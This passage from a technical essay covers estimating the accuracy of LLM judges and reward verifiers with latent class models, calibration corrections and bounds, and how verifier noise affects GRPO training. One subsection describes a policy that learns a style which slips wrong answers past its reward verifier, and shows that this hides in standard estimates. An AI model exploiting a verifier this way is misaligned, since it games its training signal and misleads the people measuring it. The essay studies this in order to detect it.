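Two solutions remain. Either θ = 0.4 and all three verifiers are better than chance, or θ = 0.6 and all three are worse than chance. Hui and Walter found the same mirror image in their design. The data can't rule it out, so the analyst has to assume that the verifiers are informative. Then J_A = 0.7, and

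Se_A = 0.48 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.90

1 − Sp_A = 0.48 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.20

The same steps give B a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and C 0.75 for both. *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (Pepe and Janes, 2005) derives closed-form solutions for three tests that show how two-way and three-way associations determine the estimates. Real counts would contain sampling error, and some samples have no valid solution. Solving for the seven unknowns uses all seven free frequencies, so none are left to check the assumptions.

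### Many raters

Formulas like these become unwieldy with more raters or more than two possible labels. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) gave an iterative method for such cases, developed for errors in patient records. Researchers now use it widely to combine labels from crowd workers. According to the documentation of Toloka's *DawidSkene* software, the method alternates between estimating how likely each label is to be the true one, given the current error rates, and re-estimating every rater's error rates, given those probabilities.

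Majority vote is a common starting point. In the example, 417 answers have at least two acceptances. Provisionally counting them all as correct gives C a sensitivity of 336/417 = 0.81. These answers include 81 that A and C accepted and B rejected. B rarely accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones, so its rejection is evidence against them, and the provisional error rates give each a 77% chance of being correct. Counting each as 0.77 of a correct answer, and weighting the other answers in the same way, lowers C's estimated sensitivity to 0.76. After many rounds of reweighting the answers and re-estimating the error rates, the probability settles at 67% and the sensitivity at 0.75, in agreement with the closed-form solution.

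Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure". It can still stop at a local optimum, so careful users run it from many starting points.

### When raters share mistakes

Both methods rely on conditional independence. Suppose verifiers X and Y are the same language model under two names, so they always give the same verdict, and Z is a separate verifier. On 1,000 answers, all three accept 340, X and Y accept another 160 that Z rejects, only Z accepts 160, and all three reject the remaining 340. Half the answers are correct, and each verifier is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. At least three explanations fit these counts exactly.

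| Explanation | Accuracy of X and Y | Accuracy of Z |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y never err | 100% | 68% |
| X and Y share all their errors | 80% | 80% |
| Z never errs, and X and Y share all their errors | 68% | 100% |

A latent class model that assumes independence can return only the first row, so it would rate the duplicated verifier as flawless and the separate one as mediocre, whichever row is true. No one could detect this problem from the counts alone, but someone who knew that X and Y were the same model would see it immediately.

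Real tests are rarely exact copies of each other, but weaker relationships between their errors can cause the same problem. Albert and Dodd (2004) showed in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* that estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence can all be biased if the model misdescribes how errors are related. Adding terms for the relationship doesn't necessarily solve this, because with few tests, models with different dependence structures may fit too similarly for the usual statistical checks to tell them apart. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of methods for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that telling them apart is typically very difficult with ten tests or fewer.

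*Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* describes two common ways to represent shared errors. One adds a dependence term to the probability of each combination of results. The other adds an unobserved trait of each case, such as the severity of infection, that affects several tests at once. Each extra term uses up a free frequency, and with three tests in one population there are none to spare.

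When errors are positively correlated across all the tests, a model that assumes independence makes the tests look too accurate, as *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* explains. That study compared laboratory techniques for reading a genetic variant, found no convincing evidence of correlated errors, and argued that independence is sometimes a fair assumption. But Pepe and Janes write that the model's estimators "have no basis" when independence fails, and they advise against using it in practice.

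In a follow-up summarised by the National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd found that the estimates no longer depended much on the assumed structure once even a small percentage of cases had a gold-standard result.

### Five tests for Campylobacter

*Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* (Asselineau, Paye and colleagues, 2018) is a careful analysis of five tests for *Campylobacter*, a common bacterial cause of diarrhoea. It uses results from stool culture, PCR and three rapid tests that use antibodies, for 623 patients in Bordeaux and Lyon. Stool culture is the usual reference. It rarely gives a false positive but misses some infections because the bacteria die easily in air.

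Five tests can give 32 patterns of results. Only 17 occurred, and only 10 of those in three or more patients. All five tests were negative for 522 patients and positive for 41. Standard formulas for judging a model's fit are unreliable when so many patterns are rare or absent, so the researchers simulated 500 datasets from each model to see how much misfit to expect from chance alone.

The first of three models assumed conditional independence, the second let all five tests share errors, and the third let only the three antibody tests share errors, since these detect similar molecules. All five tests were positive for 41 patients. The independence model predicted 34.2 such patients, and the third model predicted 40.2. The simulations rejected the first two models and only narrowly failed to reject the third. A separate check of the third model still found unexplained association between two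 pairs of tests.

The third model estimated that 10.5% of patients were infected, compared with 9.0% by culture. It estimated culture's sensitivity at 82.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 70.2% to 90.1%. The two best rapid tests both had sensitivity and specificity above 97%. Dropping any one of the antibody tests made little difference to the results.

These figures are credible because culture's modest sensitivity fits what microbiologists know about the organism, and the researchers had a biological reason for the dependence they allowed. But 10.5% of 623 is only about 65 infected patients, and Albert and Dodd's warning still applies, because another pattern of shared errors might fit the data equally well. For instance, culture, PCR and the rapid tests could all miss an infection if the stool sample contained very few bacteria, and comparing the five tests would not reveal the error.

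### Panels of language-model judges

Latent class methods are attractive for verifiers in fields without reliable answer keys because a panel of language models is easy to assemble. However, these methods require the models to make unrelated mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether nine models from seven developers do so. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority view as the truth.

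The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A formula from survey sampling converts this into the number of independent judges whose average error rate would be equally precise:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

With a correlation of 0.391 between judges, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, where fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of those pairs, all nine chose the same wrong label. When the panel was unanimous, its verdict was wrong 9.1% of the time.

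The majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, while a majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than the majority vote on these pairs, at 70.7%, and slightly better on another of Kohli's datasets. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

Some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences that most of the human labellers didn't share. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

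More capable judges don't necessarily err more independently. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had judges choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with reference labels. Ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. A latent class model fitted to those three judges' choices would probably treat many of their shared mistakes as the truth.

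Mixing strong and weak models made the judges' errors more independent. The errors of frontier models had an average correlation of 0.07 with those of the open-weight models, and a mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. A panel that is better for estimating error rates may therefore be slightly worse at grading.

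A low average correlation isn't proof of safety either, because an average over all pairs of judges can hide a group that fails together. Hossain and colleagues created an artificial case by reversing reference labels on pairs where a group of judges prone to favouring one position had already backed the other answer. As the share of reversed labels rose to 20%, the correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority was wrong more often. They recommend measuring shared errors on trusted examples, and their methods for choosing a voting rule need about 100 of them.

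### Asking one judge many times

A less demanding design is to put the same question to one judge repeatedly. *Estimation of diagnostic test accuracy* gives a "Rule of Three" that requires at least three results per patient when a single medical test is repeated. Three verdicts on an answer can include zero, one, two or three acceptances, and the frequencies of these four outcomes must sum to one. That leaves three free frequencies for the three unknowns, θ, Se and Sp.

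Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tried this on a task very close to a verifier's. Seven open-weight models judged ten times whether an answer agreed with a reference answer, under three prompts, for a total of 52,500 judgments. On the set where half the answers were correct, ten verdicts from the same model carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, so a model that misjudges an answer once will usually misjudge it again.

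The standard latent class model treats the ten verdicts as independent. A judge with a false-positive rate of 0.2 and independent errors would accept a given wrong answer all ten times about once in ten million tries. Because unanimous verdicts are so common, fitting the model pushes its estimates of both error rates towards zero, even when the judge is consistently repeating the same mistakes. Across 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, the latent class model's 95% interval for the false-positive rate never contained the value calculated from human labels. It underestimated the sum of the two error rates every time, typically by 0.31.

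Their alternative is a beta-binomial model, in which each answer has its own probability of acceptance. These probabilities vary around Se for correct answers and around 1 − Sp for wrong ones. One extra parameter describes how widely they vary, from not at all to so widely that the judge always repeats its verdict on a given answer. The model now has four unknowns, and four verdicts per answer give four free frequencies, but sometimes two different solutions fit them. Five verdicts are enough for almost all parameter values, but no number is enough if the judge always repeats its verdict.

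On the balanced set, this model's 95% intervals contained the true false-positive rate about 90% of the time, but their average width was 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. In simulations where a judge nearly always repeated itself, the model still underestimated the total error rate by about 0.19 when the true rate was 0.25. When J was below 0.2, the model's probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

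The improvement comes from an assumption about how the variation between answers is distributed. If a judge accepts a wrong answer every time because it matches a common misconception, repeating the judgment does not reveal that this particular answer is wrong.

The hidden state in this study was also agreement with the reference answer, which isn't the same as being correct. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* (Menten and Lesaffre, 2015) notes that latent class models assume all the tests correspond to the same underlying disease state. When several verifiers share an answer key, the state that best explains their agreement is likely to be whether an answer matches the key. The estimates would then miss every mistake in the key, as scoring a verifier against its own key does.

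### Training checkpoints as populations

Using Hui and Walter's design during training seems to take almost no extra work. Developers regularly save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, and a later checkpoint is usually more accurate than an early one. Running two verifiers on answers from an early and a later checkpoint would give two tests and two populations, with six free frequencies for six unknowns.

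This requires each verifier to have the same error rates at both checkpoints. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) call the equivalent assumption for a judge comparing different models "strong constancy". If it holds, a yes-or-no judge that is better than chance ranks models correctly by their pass rates, even if its error rates are unknown. With three or more score levels, as in many rubrics, the ranking may not be recoverable even if the assumption holds. Purely random verifier errors satisfy the assumption, but systematic errors generally don't, because the kinds of answers the verifier grades change with the policy.

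Suppose verifier 1 supplies the rewards and verifier 2 takes no part in training. At the early checkpoint, θ is 0.3 and both verifiers have Se = Sp = 0.9. By the late checkpoint θ has risen to 0.6, but the policy has also picked up a style that gets more wrong answers past verifier 1, whose specificity has fallen to 0.8. The errors of the two verifiers are independent throughout. With 1,000 answers from each checkpoint, the counts are:

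| | Both accept | Only verifier 1 | Only verifier 2 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 250 | 90 | 90 | 570 |
| Late | 494 | 126 | 86 | 294 |

Hui and Walter's method finds a solution that reproduces all eight counts exactly:

| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| θ, early | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| θ, late | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Verifier 1, Se | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Verifier 1, Sp | 0.90, then 0.80 | 0.94 |
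| Verifier 2, Se | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Verifier 2, Sp | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The estimates make the exploited verifier look better than the sound one and overstate the policy's final accuracy by seven percentage points, yet none of the values looks suspicious.

Choosing checkpoints closer together would leave less time for the error rates to drift, but θ would also differ less, and the method works badly when the populations are similar. Adding a third checkpoint would give nine free frequencies for seven unknowns. A poor fit could then show that some assumption had failed, though not which one, and a good fit wouldn't prove that the error rates were constant. Splitting a single checkpoint's answers by topic or difficulty would avoid drift during training, but a verifier may still do worse on hard questions than on easy ones, for the same reasons that cause spectrum bias in medicine.

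Expert review of 250 random answers from the late checkpoint would be enough to expose the problem in this example. The experts would find about 100 wrong answers, including about 20 that verifier 1 had accepted. The Hui–Walter estimates predict about 83 wrong answers, including 5 that it had accepted.

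## Correcting and bounding a pass rate with a few trusted labels

Expert review of a few hundred answers can both expose a bad estimate and help correct it. If the verifier has graded the same answers, the reviews show how often it errs, and a simple formula converts its pass rate into an estimate of the policy's true accuracy θ. Suppose that training has paused, so θ, Se and Sp stay constant, and that the experts make no mistakes.

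### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Collecting the terms that contain θ in the first section's formula for the pass rate gives

R = (1 − Sp) + J × θ

A policy that never gave a correct answer would still have a pass rate of 1 − Sp, and every percentage point of true accuracy adds J points to that. Solving for θ gives the estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for working out how common a disease is from the results of a screening test:

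θ = (R + Sp − 1) / J

In the running example, R is 0.48, Se is 0.9 and Sp is 0.8, so the estimate is 0.28/0.7 = 0.40, which is the true accuracy. With this verifier, the raw pass rate is higher than the true accuracy if the policy is right less than two-thirds of the time, and lower if it is right more often than that.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied the correction to language-model judges, whose raw pass rates developers often report as accuracies. They simulated a judge with Se = 0.9 and Sp = 0.7, using 1,000 graded answers and 200 expert labels. The usual 95% interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values of θ, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two anonymous models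 responded better. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes for calibration, the correction brought the average bias in six models' win rates close to zero.

A pass rate below 1 − Sp produces a negative estimate. Sampling error can cause this when θ is close to 0, and the usual fix is to report 0. A clearly negative estimate suggests that the assumed Se and Sp don't apply to these answers.

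### The cost of a small calibration set

In practice, Se and Sp are estimates from a calibration set, which consists of answers that both the experts and the verifier have graded. If it contains c correct answers and w wrong ones, and the verifier grades n other answers, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[R(1 − R)/n + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/c + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/w] / J²

The terms in the brackets come from sampling error in R, Se and Sp. Dividing by J² magnifies all three. The standard error is twice what the brackets alone would give when J = 0.5, and ten times what they would give when J = 0.1.

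In the running example, suppose the verifier grades 1,000 answers and the experts label 200 more from the same policy, 80 of them correct and 120 wrong. The 95% interval for the corrected pass rate is 0.40 ± 0.084. Grading a million answers instead of 1,000 would narrow it only to ± 0.072, because the uncertainty about Se and Sp remains. But the 200 answers the experts labeled are a random sample of the policy's answers, so the share they found correct, 80 out of 200, estimates θ to within ± 0.068 without any verifier.

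Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than this simple count. If Se and Sp are equal, J must exceed about 0.71 even in the most favourable case, with unlimited verdicts and a policy that is right half the time. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

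PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, combines the verifier's verdicts with the experts' count. It starts from the share of labelled answers that the experts found correct and adds a fraction of the difference between the verifier's pass rates on the unlabelled and the labelled answers. If the verifier passes 52% of the labelled answers but only 48% of the others, the labelled sample probably contains a higher share of correct answers, so the estimate moves down. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this fraction shrinks towards zero as J falls, so the method falls back on the experts' count.

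The table shows the width of the 95% interval for 1,000 verdicts and 200 expert labels when θ = 0.4. The expert labels alone give ± 0.07 in every row.

| Se | Sp | J | Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | ± 0.05 | ± 0.04 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.7 | ± 0.08 | ± 0.05 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.4 | ± 0.18 | ± 0.06 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.2 | ± 0.37 | ± 0.07 |

When experts can label a random sample of the policy's own answers, there is little reason to prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula. Its advantage is that it can use labels on other answers. For example, a team might have many labelled answers from an older model that was right half the time, and the verifier might have the same Se and Sp on both models' answers. PPI++ would then estimate the running example's accuracy at 0.45, because it relies partly on the older model's accuracy. The Rogan–Gladen formula uses the old labels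 only to estimate the verifier's error rates, so it still gives 0.40.

### Comparing two models with one calibration set

That advantage makes it tempting to calibrate a judge once and reuse the result for every model. When two models A and B share the same estimates of Se and Sp, the formula for the difference between them reduces to

θ_A − θ_B = (R_A − R_B) / J

For any J between 0 and 1, the correction can't change which model has the higher pass rate. It only enlarges the gap between the two rates, including any part of the gap that arises because the judge's error rates differ between the models.

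Take two models that are each right 60% of the time. The judge has Sp = 0.8 for both, but Se is 0.9 for model B and only 0.8 for model A, perhaps because A formats its answers unusually. The pass rates are 0.56 for A and 0.62 for B. Correcting both with B's error rates gives 0.51 and 0.60, so a spurious gap of six points grows to almost nine. Fiedler derives the general formula for this bias in model A's estimate:

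bias = [θ_A × (Se_A − Se_B) − (1 − θ_A) × (Sp_A − Sp_B)] / J_B

To see how much this matters in practice, Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning with the final choice removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. In the shared design, all the calibration labels came from Qwen's answers. These are the results for the biology questions:

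| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

Gemma's true lead over Qwen was 4.8 points, but the shared correction estimated a 33-point deficit, with an interval well below zero. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. With the same number of labels, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its interval still missed the true value.

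Part of this apparent judge error may come from the task. A model can choose the right option after flawed reasoning, and the study then counts the judge's rejection of that reasoning as a mistake. But this could also happen in many real grading schemes, and would bias a shared correction in the same way.

On the law questions, the judge's J was low for both models. The judge passed 72% of Gemma's answers when only 33% were correct, while PPI++ estimated 37%. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied, and the judge's J did not differ between them by a statistically significant amount. The shared correction still put Gemma nine points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. So a team can't justify sharing calibration between models just because it found no significant difference in J. Fiedler recommends reporting Se, Sp and J for each model with confidence intervals, and making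 weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

### Bounds on the true accuracy

An estimate of θ is only as reliable as the values of Se and Sp used to compute it. The alternative to a point estimate is partial identification, in which an analyst reports the identified set, which contains every value of θ that fits the data and the assumptions they are willing to defend.

Without outside information about the judges, that set is useless because it includes every value of θ from 0 to 1. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows this for any number of judges, whose errors may depend on one another in any way. The verdicts could be unrelated to correctness, with each pattern of verdicts equally common among right and wrong answers. In the previous section's example, 21.9% of the answers were accepted by all three verifiers. They might have accepted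 21.9% of the right answers and 21.9% of the wrong ones, and every other pattern could also be equally common in both groups. The counts would then be the same for any mix of right and wrong answers, whether 5% or 95% were correct.

Latent class models avoid this result only by assuming something about how errors are related. Assuming that right answers get at least as many acceptances as wrong ones doesn't help, since the numbers could be equal. Chen and colleagues also prove that under such weak assumptions, any method that always returns a valid 95% confidence interval must return the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time. *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (Maia Polo, Maity and colleagues, 2023) gives informative bounds on a classifier's accuracy without trusted labels, but its method needs a fitted model of how the cheap labels relate to the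 truth.

A little outside knowledge narrows the range considerably. Suppose a team can show only that Se is at least a and Sp is at least b. The verifier accepts at least a share a of the correct answers, and these can't outnumber all its acceptances, so a × θ ≤ R. In the same way, the wrong answers it rejects can't outnumber all its rejections, so b × (1 − θ) ≤ 1 − R. Rearranging gives

(R + b − 1) / b ≤ θ ≤ R / a

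With R = 0.48, a = 0.85 and b = 0.75, θ lies between 0.23/0.75 = 0.31 and 0.48/0.85 = 0.56. Both ends are possible for a verifier that accepts 480 of 1,000 answers and rejects 520. At the upper end, all 480 accepted answers are correct and make up 85% of the 565 correct answers. At the lower end, all 520 rejected answers are wrong and make up 75% of the 693 wrong ones. Chen and colleagues prove that no one can narrow this range for a yes-or-no verifier without further information.

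The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the same two ends when Se = 1 and Sp = b, and when Se = a and Sp = 1. Upper limits on Se and Sp therefore narrow the range too. If the team also knows that Se is at most 0.95 and Sp at most 0.85, the range for θ shrinks to between 0.33 and 0.47.

Chen and colleagues applied their bounds to 1,000 texts that three older language models had labelled as toxic or not. Experts had found 65% of them toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2%, with a sensitivity of 0.795 and a specificity of 0.871, which bounds the toxic share between 49.7% and 70.7%. Using the lower ends of the confidence intervals for sensitivity and specificity widened the range to 46.8–74.4%. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 were less accurate, and adding their labels didn't narrow the range. Keeping only the number of votes for each text, without recording which model cast them, widened the original range to 34.8–73.1%.

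These bounds require many labels if none have been collected yet. For a verifier with Se = 0.9 and Sp = 0.8, experts would need to label about 200 correct answers and 300 wrong ones to establish a = 0.85 and b = 0.75 with 95% confidence. Labelling 500 random answers from the policy instead would estimate θ directly to within about 0.04. The bounds are more useful when suitable labels already exist and the verifier's sensitivity and specificity are unlikely to have since fallen below a and b. Further training could violate the second condition, so it would require new random audits.

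### When the trusted labels are wrong

Lee and colleagues treat human judgment as the truth and list this as a limitation. How much it matters depends on where the labels come from.

If the experts label a random sample of the policy's answers, the corrected estimate converges to the share of answers the experts would accept, regardless of how their errors are related to the verifier's. In the running example, experts with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 would accept 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42% of the answers, so the corrected estimate would be 0.42 instead of the true 0.40. A team that knew the experts' error rates could correct for them by applying the Rogan–Gladen formula again: (0.42 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8 = 0.40.

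Labels on another model's answers can cause larger errors. Suppose the same experts label answers from a model that is right half the time, and their errors are unrelated to the verifier's. The verifier's apparent sensitivity is then 0.83 and its apparent specificity 0.73, which gives a J of 0.56 instead of 0.7. Because the correction divides by a J that is too small, it exaggerates differences in accuracy by a quarter. A policy that is right 10% of the time gets an estimate of 0, and one that is right 90% of the time gets an estimate of 1. If the verifier's verdicts instead always matched the experts', its apparent J would be 1 and the correction would do nothing. The two estimates would then be 0.18 and 0.82, which understates the difference.

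Nobody can observe how far the errors overlap, so it is safer to work out what every possible overlap would imply. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) derives the narrowest possible bounds on a test's sensitivity and specificity when the reference's error rates are known. In one example, the reference has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, half the cases are positive, and the test agrees with 90% of the reference's positives and 90% of its negatives.

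Out of 1,000 answers, then, the experts mislabel 50 of the 500 correct ones and 50 of the 500 wrong ones, and the verifier disagrees with the experts on 100. If those 100 are exactly the answers the experts mislabeled, the verifier is perfect. If the experts are right on all 100, the verifier is wrong on those and also repeats the experts' 100 mistakes, so its sensitivity and specificity are only 0.8. The truth could be anywhere between these two cases.

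Sensitivity and specificity rise and fall together along this range, which narrows the bounds on θ. If the verifier has the same error rates on another policy's answers and passes 30% of them, θ lies between 0.17 and 0.30. Treating the two error rates as unrelated would widen those bounds to 0.13 and 0.38. Obradović also considers tests with a tendency to wrongly agree, which repeat the reference's mistakes at least half the time. This tendency is plausible for a verifier that learned from the same material as the experts. Assuming it in the example limits the verifier's sensitivity and specificity to at most 0.9, and θ to at most 0.25.

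Real data can give much tighter bounds. In a study of BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test, 117 of 460 people with symptoms tested positive by PCR, and the rapid test missed 18 of them, an apparent false-negative rate of 15.4%. If PCR never gives a false positive but misses 10% of infections, as Obradović assumes from other studies, then 130 people were infected. The rapid test detected 99 of the 117, and was also positive for 5 people with negative PCR results, who may or may not have been infected. It therefore detected between 99 and 104 of the 130 infections, so its true false-negative rate was between 20% and 24%, higher than the apparent rate.

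But the bounds can be wide enough to leave open whether a test works at all. Obradović and Ziegler (2026), in *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test*, revisit an influential early study of chest CT scans for COVID-19. The scans were positive for 96.5% of patients with a positive PCR result, but also for about 74% of those with a negative one. Under the same assumptions about PCR, the data are consistent with J = 0, though that seems unlikely, because CT would have to miss more than 90% of the infections that PCR missed while catching 96.5% of the rest.

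All of these calculations need the reference's error rates, or at least a credible range for them. Obradović suggests estimating them from evidence that is too slow or invasive for routine use, such as autopsies, biopsies and patients' responses to treatment. For a verifier's trusted labels, a more careful panel could recheck a random subset, or the experts could grade cases whose outcomes later became known. Neither approach works when specialists disagree over a question that no further fact would settle. In that case, until someone chooses what counts as correct, a corrected pass rate estimates only how often those experts would accept the policy's answers.

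## What random verifier errors do to learning

The estimates in the previous section are for a policy whose training has paused. When training resumes, the verifier's errors affect the updates and so change the policy. The simplest case is random errors, whose probability depends only on whether the answer is right. In Rad and colleagues' model of GRPO under such errors, the sign of J determines whether the policy gets better or worse, and the size of J mostly affects how fast.

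### From error rates to learning speed

For a single prompt with a very large group of sampled answers, the rewards have mean R and standard deviation σ = √(R(1 − R)). An accepted answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − R)/σ, and a rejected one has −R/σ. In the running example, θ = 0.4, Se = 0.9, Sp = 0.8 and R = 0.48, so σ is about 0.50 and the advantages are about +1.04 and −0.96.

The verifier accepts nine in ten right answers, so their average advantage is 0.9 × 1.04 − 0.1 × 0.96 = +0.84. It accepts two in ten wrong answers, which gives them an average of 0.2 × 1.04 − 0.8 × 0.96 = −0.56. The gap between the two averages is 1.40, and in general

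gap = J / σ

With a perfect verifier, J is 1 and σ is 0.49, so the gap is 2.04.

Rad and colleagues turn this gap into an equation for the share of wrong answers, w = 1 − θ:

dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × w² × (1 − w)²

Here t counts training steps and η is the size of each step. The product w(1 − w) enters twice. It enters once because an update contrasts right answers with wrong ones, and there is little to contrast when either kind is rare. It enters again because the update shifts the log-odds of a wrong answer, and a given shift changes the probability less near 0 or 1 than near one half. Neither effect depends on the verifier, so at the start the running example's policy learns at about 69% (1.40/2.04) of the speed it would have with a perfect verifier.

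A fuller version of the model allows for several kinds of right and wrong answers. When J is positive, the kind of right answer that was most common at the start gradually replaces the other right ones, while the remaining wrong answers become more evenly spread across their kinds. These shifts change the speed of learning but not its direction.

### Three regimes

Everything in the equation apart from J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the share of wrong answers rises or falls. If J is positive, the share falls towards zero. If J is zero, the expected change is zero and the policy drifts at random. If J is negative, the share rises towards one as training continues.

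The threshold depends little on the share of the verifier's verdicts that are right. Suppose a verifier has Se = 0.3 and Sp = 0.8, and the policy is right 90% of the time. About 65% of the verdicts are then wrong, and nearly all of these reject right answers. But right answers still pass more often than wrong ones (30% against 20%), so J is 0.1 and the policy should improve.

Rad and colleagues conclude that when J is positive, training with a noisy verifier leads to the same policy as training with a perfect one, but more slowly. Their rule of thumb is that training with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps. This rule ignores σ, which also differs between the two verifiers and changes as the policy improves.

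### Why the last errors take longest

Solving the equation numerically for the running example shows the effect of σ. Going from 40% to 90% accuracy takes 1.5 times as many steps as with a perfect verifier, and going from 40% to 99% takes 2.6 times as many.

False negatives cause the slowdown late in training. With a perfect verifier, almost every reward is 1 by the end of training, so σ is tiny, and dividing by it magnifies the penalty on the few remaining wrong answers. A verifier that rejects a tenth of all right answers keeps σ at about 0.3 however good the policy gets. When 990 of 1,000 answers are right, the verifier in the running example rejects 107 answers, 99 of which are right.

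In the model, the share of wrong answers after t training steps eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² with a perfect verifier, but only in proportion to 1/t if there are any false negatives. Cutting that share to a tenth takes about 3.2 times as many steps with a perfect verifier and ten times as many with false negatives. If the verifier's only errors are false positives, the share still falls in proportion to 1/t², but with a larger constant.

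The contrast is less stark in practice because real groups are small. If a perfect verifier rejects the only wrong answer in a group of 16, that answer's advantage is −3.87, however rare wrong answers have become. The share of wrong answers therefore ends up falling as 1/t even in clean training. At this group size, late training with the running example's verifier would be about half as fast as clean training.

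### What the model assumes

The main assumption is that the verifier's errors are random, which keeps Se and Sp constant during training. Systematic errors break it.

The policy must also get some answers right to begin with, or training can stall, because an update can only reinforce answers that the policy samples. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) describes a small base model that answered only 0.08% of school mathematics questions correctly without worked examples in its prompt. At that rate, about 99.4% of its groups of eight answers would have contained no right answer, and only about 40 of 6,400 groups would have provided anything to learn from. Adding three worked examples raised accuracy to 18.3%.

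The equation also treats each prompt separately, follows the average update and takes small, plain gradient steps. Actual training shares one set of weights across all prompts and usually uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales each update according to the size of recent ones. A uniformly weaker signal may therefore harm learning less than the equation predicts.

Hou's results fit that idea. With 10% of verdicts flipped at random, two training runs kept 91% and 106% of the accuracy gained with an exact verifier. With 30% flipped, two runs kept 61% and 83% on a different set of questions. GRPO's normalisation doesn't cancel the loss of signal, although Hou argues that it does. Flipped verdicts are still zeros and ones, so their standard deviation doesn't shrink along with the gap, and J/σ falls.

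### Testing the threshold

Rad and colleagues tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight language model, to write Python. They ran each program against unit tests, then flipped the verdicts at chosen rates. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps, with eight answers per prompt. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | Se | Sp | Accuracy after training |
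|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changes where the model predicts it will. The second row uses the same error rates as the running example, and that policy gained 5.8 points, compared with 8.0 with clean rewards.

The last row is harder to explain, because a J of −0.1 should cause only slow damage. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing policies may write longer answers, which hit the length limit and score zero even when they might have been right. That would push the real J below −0.1.

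These runs are better evidence that noise slows learning than that it leaves final accuracy unchanged. Accuracy was still rising when training stopped, so it is unknown whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

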